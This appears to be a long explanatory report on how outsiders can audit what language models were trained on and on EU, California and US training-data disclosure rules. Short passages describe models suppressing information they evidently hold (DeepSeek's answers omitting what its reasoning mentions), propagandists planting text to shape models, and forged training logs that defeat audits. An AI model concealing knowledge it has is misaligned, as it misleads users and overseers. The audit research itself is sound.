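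The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, which was at least as high as their rates for ordinary web phrases. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, even though official Chinese is full of stock expressions, because the researchers estimated that the state-coordinated phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones.

The team deliberately chose common, characteristic phrases, which models memorise most easily, so the 3% to 10% is not the share of state media that the models have memorised. A newspaper with few repeated phrases would probably score much lower even if the corpus contained all of its text.

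In 2026 the team repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that the newer models completed phrases at much higher rates than the older ones. They still completed state-coordinated phrases at least as often as phrases from web text.

Part of the increase may come from changes in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the project's page on the rerun, the team now counts the right ending anywhere in a reply, not just at the start. The team applied this rule to the older models too, but their replies were capped at 64 tokens, compared with 256 for the newer models, and a longer reply has more chances to include a match. The newer models were also told to continue the text without commenting on it. The comparison between the two kinds of phrase is more reliable because each model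 was tested on both under the same conditions.

A completed phrase also doesn't identify the website it came from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete exactly. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Near-copies and fragments had stayed in the corpus, and some passages, such as counting sequences, were easy to predict. Deleting partial matches as well reduced the figure to about 1%.

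A model that completes a line from the *People's Daily* may never have trained on the newspaper's own website, because few of the matching pages in the open corpus came from known government or news sites.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* means testing statistically whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training on a text makes it slightly more predictable to the model, so the simplest test flags any text with a low enough perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it. One refinement, called Zlib after a file-compression program, adjusts for how much the text can be compressed, since repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it. Most of these tests need the probabilities the model assigns to the text, which many commercial services withhold.

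Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen training text than to a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on Olmo 2, whose corpus anyone can search. It paired training texts with outside texts that had similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. The best tests reached an AUC of 0.68, but only about 0.61 on pretraining text, which is where newspaper articles would normally be. The tests worked better on larger models, but improved little beyond 13 billion parameters. They did far better on problems from purpose-built mathematics datasets, but those results don't show how well the tests would work on news articles.

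Better tests might not help much. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a test that was close to ideal. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on random halves of a dataset, so they could compare models that had seen a given text with models that hadn't. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained the models the usual way, with one pass through the data. For one small model, making two passes through half as much data raised it from 0.62 to 0.74. This fits the explanation in *Gap-K%* (2026) that results are weak because texts appear only a few times in a massive corpus.

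Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how well their membership test worked on a text and whether the model could reproduce it. A membership test could therefore detect an article that the model can't complete, or miss one that it can.

### Tests that mostly detected dates

Many earlier papers reported better results, often because their training texts and outside texts came from different years. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its training texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its outside texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. The best published test on WikiMIA identified 43.2% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the outside texts.

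In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to identify the training texts in WikiMIA without using a language model. A program that checked only the dates mentioned in each text found 52.3% of them. A second program, which looked at all the words, found 94.7%. A high score on WikiMIA is therefore no evidence that a test detects training data, since a test can get one by telling old pages from new ones.

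Even texts written a month apart can differ in detectable ways. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference with a March submission deadline. Researchers still use test sets flawed by date differences. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) evaluates a new test partly on BookMIA, where the texts from outside the training data come from later books, though it also uses a set designed to reduce date differences.

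Auditors also can't correct for the date effect by subtracting a fixed amount. When Shi and colleagues replaced their matched training texts with randomly chosen ones, the AUC changed by as much as 0.42, rising in some cases and falling in others. On mathematical web pages, for example, the perplexity test's AUC rose by 0.29, while Zlib's fell by 0.31.

### From one article to a whole newspaper

Weak evidence about single articles can become strong evidence about a newspaper. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes pooling a faint signal over a whole dataset as a much easier problem than testing one text. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.61 means that training texts score about 0.4 standard deviations higher on average:

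gap = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.61) ≈ 0.4

That gap is too small to distinguish from noise in a single article. With two groups of 200 articles, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/200) = 0.1, so the gap would be four standard errors wide.

Pooling strengthens every other difference too. If one newspaper's house style makes its articles 0.4 standard deviations more predictable than another's, comparing 200 articles from each will give an equally strong result, whatever was in the training corpus. The auditor needs to compare a newspaper's articles with others from the same newspaper that the model can't have trained on. Newer articles bring back the date problem, and unpublished drafts are usually less polished than the final versions.

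In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that this problem has no general solution. To accuse a developer fairly, an auditor must know how often a membership inference test would flag an article if the model had not trained on it. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model without the article. Other sites also quote and write about a news story once it is published, so the test could flag the original article even if the model never trained on it.

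They propose that publishers plant evidence in advance. A newspaper could generate 1,000 random strings, choose one by lot and hide it in the code of its web pages. Later it would measure how predictable the model finds each string. If the model never trained on the chosen string, the chance that this string ranks among the k most predictable is:

false-positive rate ≤ k / 1,000

A top-ten ranking would therefore happen by luck at most 1% of the time. People are unlikely to quote a meaningless string, so the copying problem mostly disappears. But a developer's cleaning software could remove the string and keep the article, so a poor ranking wouldn't show that the newspaper had been left out of the training data.

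### What a tokenizer reveals

Before training, developers build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text, merges that pair into one token, and repeats. The list of merges is often public, even for closed models, because customers need it to estimate their bills.

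Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realised that the order of the merges gives away the mix of text. At each step, the chosen pair must have been at least as frequent as every other pair. If αᵢ is the share of category i in the text and cᵢ(pair) is how often a pair occurs in that category, then:

Σ αᵢ cᵢ(chosen pair) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(any other pair)

These invented counts, per thousand pairs of letters, show how the inequality works for a mix of English and Spanish:

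| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 2 |
| d + e | 8 | 26 |
| i + n | 24 | 6 |

Let a be the share of English. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "de", then 30a + 2(1 − a) ≥ 8a + 26(1 − a), so English makes up at least 52% of the text. If it then merged "de" before "in", English makes up at most 56%. Two merges narrow the share to a range of four percentage points, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges. The researchers' samples never match the tokenizer's training text exactly, so they looked for the mix that violated the inequalities least.

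In tests on five known languages, estimates by Hayase and colleagues were typically off by around 0.02 percentage points. The typical error was above one point for five kinds of mostly English text, such as books, Wikipedia and web pages. They estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, including 2.8% in Russian, and that about 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was computer code.

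The method is therefore useful for checking how much text a developer used in a language where state media are prominent, but it almost certainly can't measure political leaning. Left-wing and right-wing newspapers in the same language spell words the same way, so the pairs of letters in "immigration" are the same whatever the article argues. Word choice differs more in phrases, such as "illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant", but this kind of tokenizer doesn't merge across words. Even if one newspaper used "alien" slightly more often, the effect would be far smaller than the differences between books and web pages, which are already the hardest to measure.

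A tokenizer may also be trained on different text from the model. For the first Llama model, Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data, but the estimate from the tokenizer was 23.1%. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer begins with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's, so those merges can't be used to infer which sources Meta chose. A developer may also drop a newspaper from its next corpus and keep the same tokenizer.

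### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

When a chatbot leaves something out, the cause may be a gap in its training data or later training to avoid the subject. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates "hard censorship", in which a chatbot refuses to answer, from "soft censorship", in which it answers but omits something essential. A soft omission could have either cause. Hard censorship is easier to attribute, because an error that cites moderation or a repeated stock refusal is unlikely to result from a lack of knowledge.

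One way to tell whether censorship comes from a model itself or only from a filter on the company's website is to run an openly published model privately. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persists when people do this, so at least some of it must be in the model, as a result of either pretraining or post-training.

Comparing models that share the same pretraining helps show whether filtering of the pretraining corpus explains what a model refuses to discuss. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and two reasoning models built from it, one by DeepSeek and one by Perplexity. DeepSeek's version refused to discuss very different topics than Llama did. Both started from the same pretrained model, so filtering of the pretraining corpus can't explain the difference.

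Perplexity's version resisted this censorship, but refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party reappeared in a compressed copy. Perplexity's training had apparently suppressed the behaviour without fully removing it.

A model's visible reasoning can also help show whether the model lacks information or is leaving it out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) uses DeepSeek's reasoning to study what its final answers omit. If the reasoning mentions a protest and the answer doesn't, the model has the information, but something later in the process is suppressing it.

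Comparing models from different developers is less informative. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their questions, but the two models differ in their corpora, their post-training and the laws their developers must follow. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine recent models in both Chinese and English. Training on state media should mainly affect answers in Chinese, so post-training explains an equally clear lean in English somewhat better, but a corpus with more Chinese text could also contribute.

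Asking a model the same question in two languages can rule out some explanations for its answers. If it describes a protest in English but not in Chinese, the information is in the model. A stock refusal in Chinese would point to post-training, while a vague or mistaken answer might just reflect censors' removal of most accounts of the protest from the Chinese web.

These methods work because the information they find was in the model but suppressed in its answers. None of the studies identifies a source that a developer left out. To identify one, an auditor has to rule out suppression and then show that the model is missing more information than ordinary forgetting would explain.

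### A test for an excluded newspaper

Suppose an auditor suspects that a developer left out a newspaper called the *Courier*. For comparison, the auditor chooses the *Herald*, which publishes about as many articles in the same language, on similar subjects, with a similar paywall. The auditor takes 1,000 twenty-word phrases from each, one per article, from the same months, and drops any that a web search finds on other sites. The auditor gives the model the first ten words of each phrase, with search off, then repeats the test on another company's model. All the results are invented.

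| Phrases completed | Model under suspicion | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| *Courier* | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| *Herald* | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |

In the model under suspicion, the two newspapers are four percentage points apart. The overall rate is 4%, so the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.04 × 0.96 × 2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The gap is about 4.6 standard errors, which chance in the choice of phrases would produce roughly once in 200,000 tests. This shows that the model completes the two newspapers' phrases at different rates, but not that the developer excluded the *Courier*. The *Courier* may have a more varied style, or fewer sites may have copied it before deduplication.

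A fairer comparison is with newspapers known to be in the corpus, whose rates also vary. Suppose the auditor tests 20 newspapers that the developer has licensed for training, and their rates average 6% with a standard deviation of two points. The *Courier* is then only two standard deviations below the average. If the rates follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of included newspapers, or one in 44, would score that low. This still suggests that the *Courier* was excluded, but much less strongly than a probability of one in 200,000 would.

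The evidence is much weaker if the auditor tested 200 newspapers without suspecting any in particular. Even if the developer had excluded none of them, about 200 × 0.023 ≈ 5 would score as low as the *Courier*, and the chance of finding at least one would be 99%. If four of those five happened to be conservative, the auditor could wrongly conclude that the developer had excluded mostly conservative newspapers.

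The usual correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm, say 5%, by the number of newspapers tested. With 200 newspapers, that leaves 0.025% for each, so a newspaper would have to score about 3.5 standard deviations below the average to be flagged as excluded. That cutoff is 6 − 3.5 × 2 = −1%, so even a newspaper with no completed phrases would not be flagged. A completion test like this one therefore can't pick an excluded newspaper out of 200.

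An auditor who names the suspected source in advance doesn't need the correction. Testing a fresh set of phrases would guard against an unlucky sample, but it wouldn't help if the *Courier*'s style is harder to memorise. The second model is more useful for checking that, because it completes the two newspapers' phrases equally often. The *Courier*'s phrases are therefore probably not unusually difficult, and the gap more likely comes from something the first developer did. The auditor could also add multiple-choice questions about facts that only the *Courier* reported.

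Even a convincing gap wouldn't show whether the *Courier* had blocked the developer's crawler or a filter had removed its pages. Splitting the phrases by year of publication could help. If the model completes the *Courier*'s older phrases as often as the *Herald*'s and falls behind only on those published after the *Courier* blocked the crawler, the block is the likely cause. A low rate in every year would fit a blocklist or a filter better.

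The developer could check its own records to see which sources a model was trained on, but outsiders would have to trust those records. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can forge a training log that appears to prove the model was trained without a particular text, even when that text was in the training data.

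## What disclosure rules require now

With a developer's own records, outsiders could answer many questions that they can now only investigate through tests. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of those records, and the US government asks for documentation from companies that sell it language models. China's 5% rule instead limits which sources developers may use.

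Lawmakers had copyright, privacy and consumer choice in mind more than politics, so the rules cover some of the choices behind political answers and miss others:

| Rule or practice | Cutoffs | Freezes | Included sources | Excluded sources | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Month of latest data collection, and crawl period | No | Large public datasets and the top 10% of crawled websites | General methods for opt-outs and illegal content | Very broad size ranges |
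| EU technical documentation, for regulators only | Not specifically | No | Where the data came from | How the company selected and filtered data | Number of data points |
| California's AB 2013 | Collection period and date of first use | No | Sources or owners, in summary | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data | Number of data points, in ranges |
| US federal purchasing rules | Not specifically | No | Not specifically | Not specifically | No |
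| Voluntary practice at commercial companies | Usually one date, but two at Anthropic | Partly, where companies publish dated system prompts | Broad categories | Rarely | Rarely |

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers both pretraining and post-training.

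On the form, the company must give the month it last collected training data and say whether it keeps training the model on new data after that. If it ran its own crawlers, it must also give the months crawling began and ended. These dates are useful, but they don't give an effective cutoff, since one late batch of example answers can set the last collection date for the whole model.

The required detail about sources depends on how the company got them:

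- For public datasets, it must name any that supplies more than 3% of the public data of one type, such as text or video.
- For websites it crawled, it must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller firms list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
- For licensed material, it must disclose only whether it has such licences and what types of content they cover.

A contract with a newspaper group could therefore appear as nothing more than a ticked box.

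The 10% rule is also hard to apply. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty about whether to rank websites separately for each type of content and how to measure their size. If a newspaper's site supplies 400,000 articles of 5 kilobytes each, or 2 gigabytes, and a video site supplies 1,000 hours at a gigabyte an hour, the video site counts 500 times as much in a single ranking by file size. Newspapers might not make that list, though the same newspaper could be near the top of a ranking of text alone.

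Even a full list would be better evidence of what a company included than of what it left out. A newspaper missing from the list might have been too small for the top 10%, or it might have reached the model through Common Crawl, which companies report as a dataset rather than site by site. The Commission recommends that companies tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a particular site, but companies don't have to do so.

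Companies don't have to disclose the mix of sources. They report the total amount of text by choosing one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3 (about 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining) and talkie (260 billion) fall in the same range, although Olmo 3's corpus is about 21 times the size of talkie's.

The form covers filters mainly where they remove illegal content, and the Commission excludes "data selection practices" that make a model more capable. A company that uses only part of a large public dataset must describe in general terms how it chose that part. It doesn't have to do this for data it crawls itself, so it could use a quality classifier to discard most of the political text it crawled without disclosing this in the summary.

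The form doesn't cover data freezes either. While a company keeps training a model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. If it stops updating the model, it doesn't need to publish a new summary. Retrieved data is also exempt unless the model learns from it, because the Act refers only to training. The same reasoning would exempt facts in a system prompt. In a footnote, the Commission concedes that the influence of retrieved data on answers "may be significant".

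Regulators can learn more than the public. The AI Act also requires companies to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected, cleaned and filtered it, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice includes a standard form for the documentation, but joining the Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's FAQ. An official who suspected that a filter had removed one side's newspapers could therefore ask how the company chose its sources, but a voter or researcher has no right to that information.

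### What companies have published under the EU rules

The duty to publish summaries took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Since then, companies that fail to comply have risked a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

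In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not yet published training data summaries. They found five summaries from other developers, four of which passed their assessment. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, got top marks throughout, so a small team can write a good summary.

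OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, just before enforcement began. Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated 2 July, although Google put the first of those models on the EU market in November 2025.

On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries, only one of them from a Chinese company. The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, mostly gave C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. The grades depend on the lab's reading of the law, which the AI Office may not share. Its finding that no company had named the specific websites it crawled needs little interpretation. Many companies also listed Common Crawl without giving the version. Each version has a date, so auditors could use it to work out which copies of a news site were available for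 training.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared the following month and has the same two gaps. It does give dates, though, and puts the end of crawling at about May 2026. This fits Li and colleagues' evidence that the model's training ran past its stated cutoff of 30 April.

The summary also gives a later date, for "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". GPT-6 Astra reached the EU market on 3 September, four weeks later. Training Olmo 3, a much smaller model, took about eight weeks, so the August data probably came from post-training. The August date therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra knows the political news up to then.

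Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is less informative about dates. It covers Gemini 3 Pro and later models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash in a single document. For the latest date of data collection, Google gives Gemini 3 Pro's "knowledge cut-off", January 2025, and adds that it may update models later. It gives the same answer for the crawl period, with no start date.

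A model's knowledge cutoff can differ from the date its training data was collected. Google reports in its summary that it used publicly available Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data. The first of these models came out in November 2025, so the data almost certainly dates from well after the January 2025 cutoff. Readers can't tell which models in the family were trained on it.

For political answers, the weakest part of the disclosures is the description of sources. Instead of the list of websites, OpenAI names categories such as research repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". Google names the educational, government, legal and research sectors. Neither mentions news, although the Commission's form gives it as an example of a type of website. The form's question on commercial licences offers only "yes" and "no", but OpenAI added "Other"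 and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives.

OpenAI is more specific about how it excludes websites for copyright infringement. It uses the US Trade Representative's list of markets notorious for piracy as a signal. The list is public, so outsiders can see part of the basis for this filter, which is rare. The filter is unlikely to have much effect on answers to political questions.

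### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, if Californians can use them. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics, listed in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. Five of these bear on the choices behind political answers:

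- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the number of data points, which may be a range;
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
- the period in which the data was collected, and whether collection continues;
- the dates when the developer first used the datasets.

The other topics concern matters such as copyright, personal information and synthetic data.

The law goes further than the EU form in one respect, because it requires developers to disclose any data cleaning and its purpose, which clearly covers quality filters. But it doesn't require them to disclose what a filter removed or to publish an equivalent of the EU form's top 10% list. Developers must publish a summary before each release or substantial modification, so leaving a model unchanged creates no new duty.

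An earlier draft of the law would have required developers to disclose when they first and last used a dataset, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law requires only the first of those dates, so it reveals less about dropped sources. If a developer had disclosed that it last used a newspaper archive in 2023, for example, readers would have known that its later models were trained without it.

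The published summaries are very general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI writes that it began collecting data in about 2018, still collects it, and first used its datasets in 2021. Those dates span every version of ChatGPT, so a user can't tell from them whether a particular model has data on last year's election. OpenAI also writes that it cleans the data using "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy.

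The dates don't fit easily with OpenAI's EU summary either, which puts the start of crawling for GPT-6 Astra at about March 2013. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so someone else must have collected the earliest pages. The 2018 starting date OpenAI gave in California may cover only its own collection, but the company doesn't explain the difference. The 2021 date presumably excludes older systems, since OpenAI had trained GPT-3 by 2020.

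Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the law's topics in order, under numbered headings, which makes it easier to compare with the statute. Its description of sources is just as broad: "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". xAI's summary also names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

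According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), the first filings from Anthropic and OpenAI stop well short of detailing particular datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model their summaries on these two.

AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's justice department has requested money to monitor compliance.

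### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It published its own limited summary the next day, and in January it asked a federal court to block enforcement against it while the case continued. The company made three constitutional claims:

- Revealing its datasets would destroy trade secrets, which amounts to taking property without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment.
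- The law forces the company to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.
- Terms such as "dataset" are too vague to follow, contrary to the Fourteenth Amendment.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law but accepted that xAI had the right to sue. xAI had disclosed only part of what the law might require, and California would not rule out taking action against it (PPC Land, 2026).

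The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but rejected xAI's trade-secret claim at this stage because its arguments were too general. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data. The judge also rejected the vagueness claim, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint and that a list of topics gives fair warning even if it isn't complete.

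The free-speech claim was closer. A law that makes a company give information directly to the public normally faces strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and closely fits it. Commercial speech is an exception, and the judge thought the exception probably applied because the summaries help people choose between products. California would then have to meet an easier test, showing that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The judge found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under that test, but not the likelihood it needed for an injunction.

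xAI argued that California was targeting its training data to influence the viewpoints its models express, and pointed to a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the judge's answer that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and that nothing in the law's text suggested a plan to regulate or censor models. The judge accepted that some people might choose a model by the perceived political bias of its training data, and called this a factor that consumers "are entitled to consider".

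That passage gives some legal support to the political use of training-data summaries, but it is an early view in an unfinished case. The judge also left room for xAI to show later that high-level summaries don't help consumers much, and the published summaries could help it do so. California may struggle to show what a consumer learns from OpenAI's five paragraphs if they are enough to comply, but xAI's trade-secret complaint becomes stronger if the law requires much more.

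xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In its opening brief it argued that the state had defended the law only by appealing to "consumer curiosity", which the lower court had acknowledged was not a sufficient interest, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). It later added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

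Bonta called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argued that they help people work out where a system's biases or limitations might come from. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief supporting the law. The institute argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about commercial products circulate.

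When the appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question matters for any wider rule because an argument for disclosing a collection period might also justify disclosing every filter and system prompt.

Popular AI found no decision in the appeal as of 28 November. It concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a ruling either way would leave the constitutional claims open. The district court has paused its proceedings until the appeal ends, and developers must keep publishing summaries in the meantime.

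### What federal agencies ask of vendors

The US government's rules on political bias in AI apply to the language models that federal agencies buy. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete, and a chatbot that flatly denies recent news fails to do this.

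Under the second rule, developers must not *intentionally* build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer whose ordinary quality filter removed a newspaper would probably not break this rule, even if the removal tilted the answers.

The order lets vendors show compliance through system prompts, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The White House budget office's guidance of December 2025 tells agencies to obtain basic documentation, such as a model, system or data card, which is a short technical description. Vendors could include cutoffs and sources in this documentation, but the guidance has no list of questions about them like California's. The documents go to the agency that buys the model, so other users may never see them.

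### What companies disclose voluntarily

Cutoff dates are the most common voluntary disclosure. Anthropic gives two for each model, a reliable knowledge cutoff and a later training data cutoff. The date requested on the EU form is more like the training data cutoff. The reliable knowledge cutoff would be more useful to someone asking Claude Haiku 4.5 about an election in April 2025, because it is two months before the election, but no law requires Anthropic to publish it.

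Published system prompts, such as Anthropic's and xAI's, can also help show when a provider stopped updating the facts it supplies. None of the legal rules covers that date.

Companies volunteer much less about sources. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score AI companies on what they disclose, found that training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Olmo 3 is an exception, because an auditor can search its training data for a particular newspaper. An auditor of GPT-6 Astra has to start with the description "community and general-interest sites".

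## Should disclosure cover cutoffs, freezes and filters?

Under the current rules, outsiders learn a few dates and some broad categories of sources, but little about exclusions and almost nothing about freezes. Researchers and campaigners want developers to publish more, largely because testing has limits. Someone who studies a chatbot's answers can rarely identify a newspaper that the developer left out, and can hardly ever tell why.

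Ceron and colleagues argue for documenting training data rather than balancing it. They consider real political neutrality impossible, since giving every opinion the same room could mean making space for defences of Nazism. They want the make-up of the data to be "documented and legible" so that auditors can trace a model's behaviour to its causes, and they suggest that policymakers ask developers to explain specific curation choices.

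Readers of the *People's Daily* know who publishes it, but Waight and colleagues, who studied Chinese state media in training data, worry that users can't see the source when a chatbot makes the same claims. Brandon Stewart, one of the team, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". The team's article in Good Authority calls for greater transparency about training data.

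Dates matter to users for a similar reason. An Arizona voter who gets an outdated ballot deadline from a chatbot can't tell from the answer that the law has changed. Auditors need dates too. When Claude Sonnet 5 gave different judgments on six days in September 2026, Vasilyev could have used a public record of changes to check whether Anthropic had switched the model, the instructions or neither.

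Other supporters of disclosure object to letting companies choose what to disclose. Stephany Kim, a legal fellow at the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues in the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that the builders of these systems shouldn't also be "deciding what the public gets to know about them". According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of researchers told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data.

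Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares California's summaries to an ingredient label. The comparison slightly overstates how useful the summaries are. A label works because people with a peanut allergy know what peanuts do to them, but nobody knows how an extra 3% of tabloid text affects a model's answers about housing. For now, disclosure would probably help researchers more than consumers.

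### Trade secrets, propaganda and lawsuits

xAI (2026) described protecting its datasets as "critical" to its competitive position in a brief to the Supreme Court in a pharmaceutical case. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains why AI companies depend on secrecy more than most. Copyright requires a human author, which model weights lack. Patents cover specific inventions, but much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing and know-how. A trade secret loses its legal protection once the public knows it.

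Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic published their California summaries "without apparent difficulty". But those summaries were so vague that they are weak evidence of how easily companies could comply with a stricter law. Musser expects more detailed disclosure requirements to face challenges under the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation. The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in a 1984 pesticide case, and a federal appeals court later struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. Musser suggests having companies submit information to the government without a promise of permanent secrecy, and letting them claim compensation through arbitration.

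Secrecy is much more valuable for some facts than for others. A rival could gain a lot from a list of source weights, which may have taken many test models to work out, but almost nothing from learning that a model's legal texts stop in March.

Disclosure could also help propagandists. Musser warns that even general information about how a developer collects data can help someone plant text online to change a model's behaviour. A government that knew a developer repeated one encyclopedia seven times in its training data would know where to concentrate its editors. If it also knew which of its own websites the developer excluded, it could move the articles to new sites.

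Secrecy hasn't kept propaganda out of training data so far, though, since commercial models can complete phrases from it. Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets often make their articles free, while independent newspapers need paying subscribers. Developers could still withhold the details that would help propagandists most, such as exact weights and the rules for scoring pages. Publishing a model's sources only after it is finished would protect that model, but its successor will probably use many of the same sources.

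The third risk is lawsuits from copyright holders. According to Popular AI, even California's brief summaries could give an illustrator a dataset and a collection period to check. A full list of websites would give a publisher far more to check. Disclosure doesn't make a lawful use unlawful, and a company that has broken the law has a weak case for secrecy. However, a developer that fears being sued may drop the newspapers most likely to sue and keep sites that welcome crawlers. Since reputable news sites block AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do, this could make the corpus less reliable. Showing the list only to a regulator would avoid most of this problem.

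### Vague summaries, unread notices and small effects

An accurate list of sources may not show how often a developer used each one. Suppose two developers collect the same articles, 1,000 in favour of a rent cap from one newspaper and 1,000 against it from another. Their lists of sources would be identical. If the first developer uses every article once, the stance of its text is 0. If the second uses each article in favour seven times and each article against once, the stance of its text is (7,000 − 1,000) / 8,000 = 0.75.

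This is a good argument against the present forms, but not against disclosure. California's law doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, as LawAI notes, so companies have had little reason to write more than a few paragraphs. A better form would have companies report proportions, at least for broad groups of sources such as news, government sites and encyclopedias.

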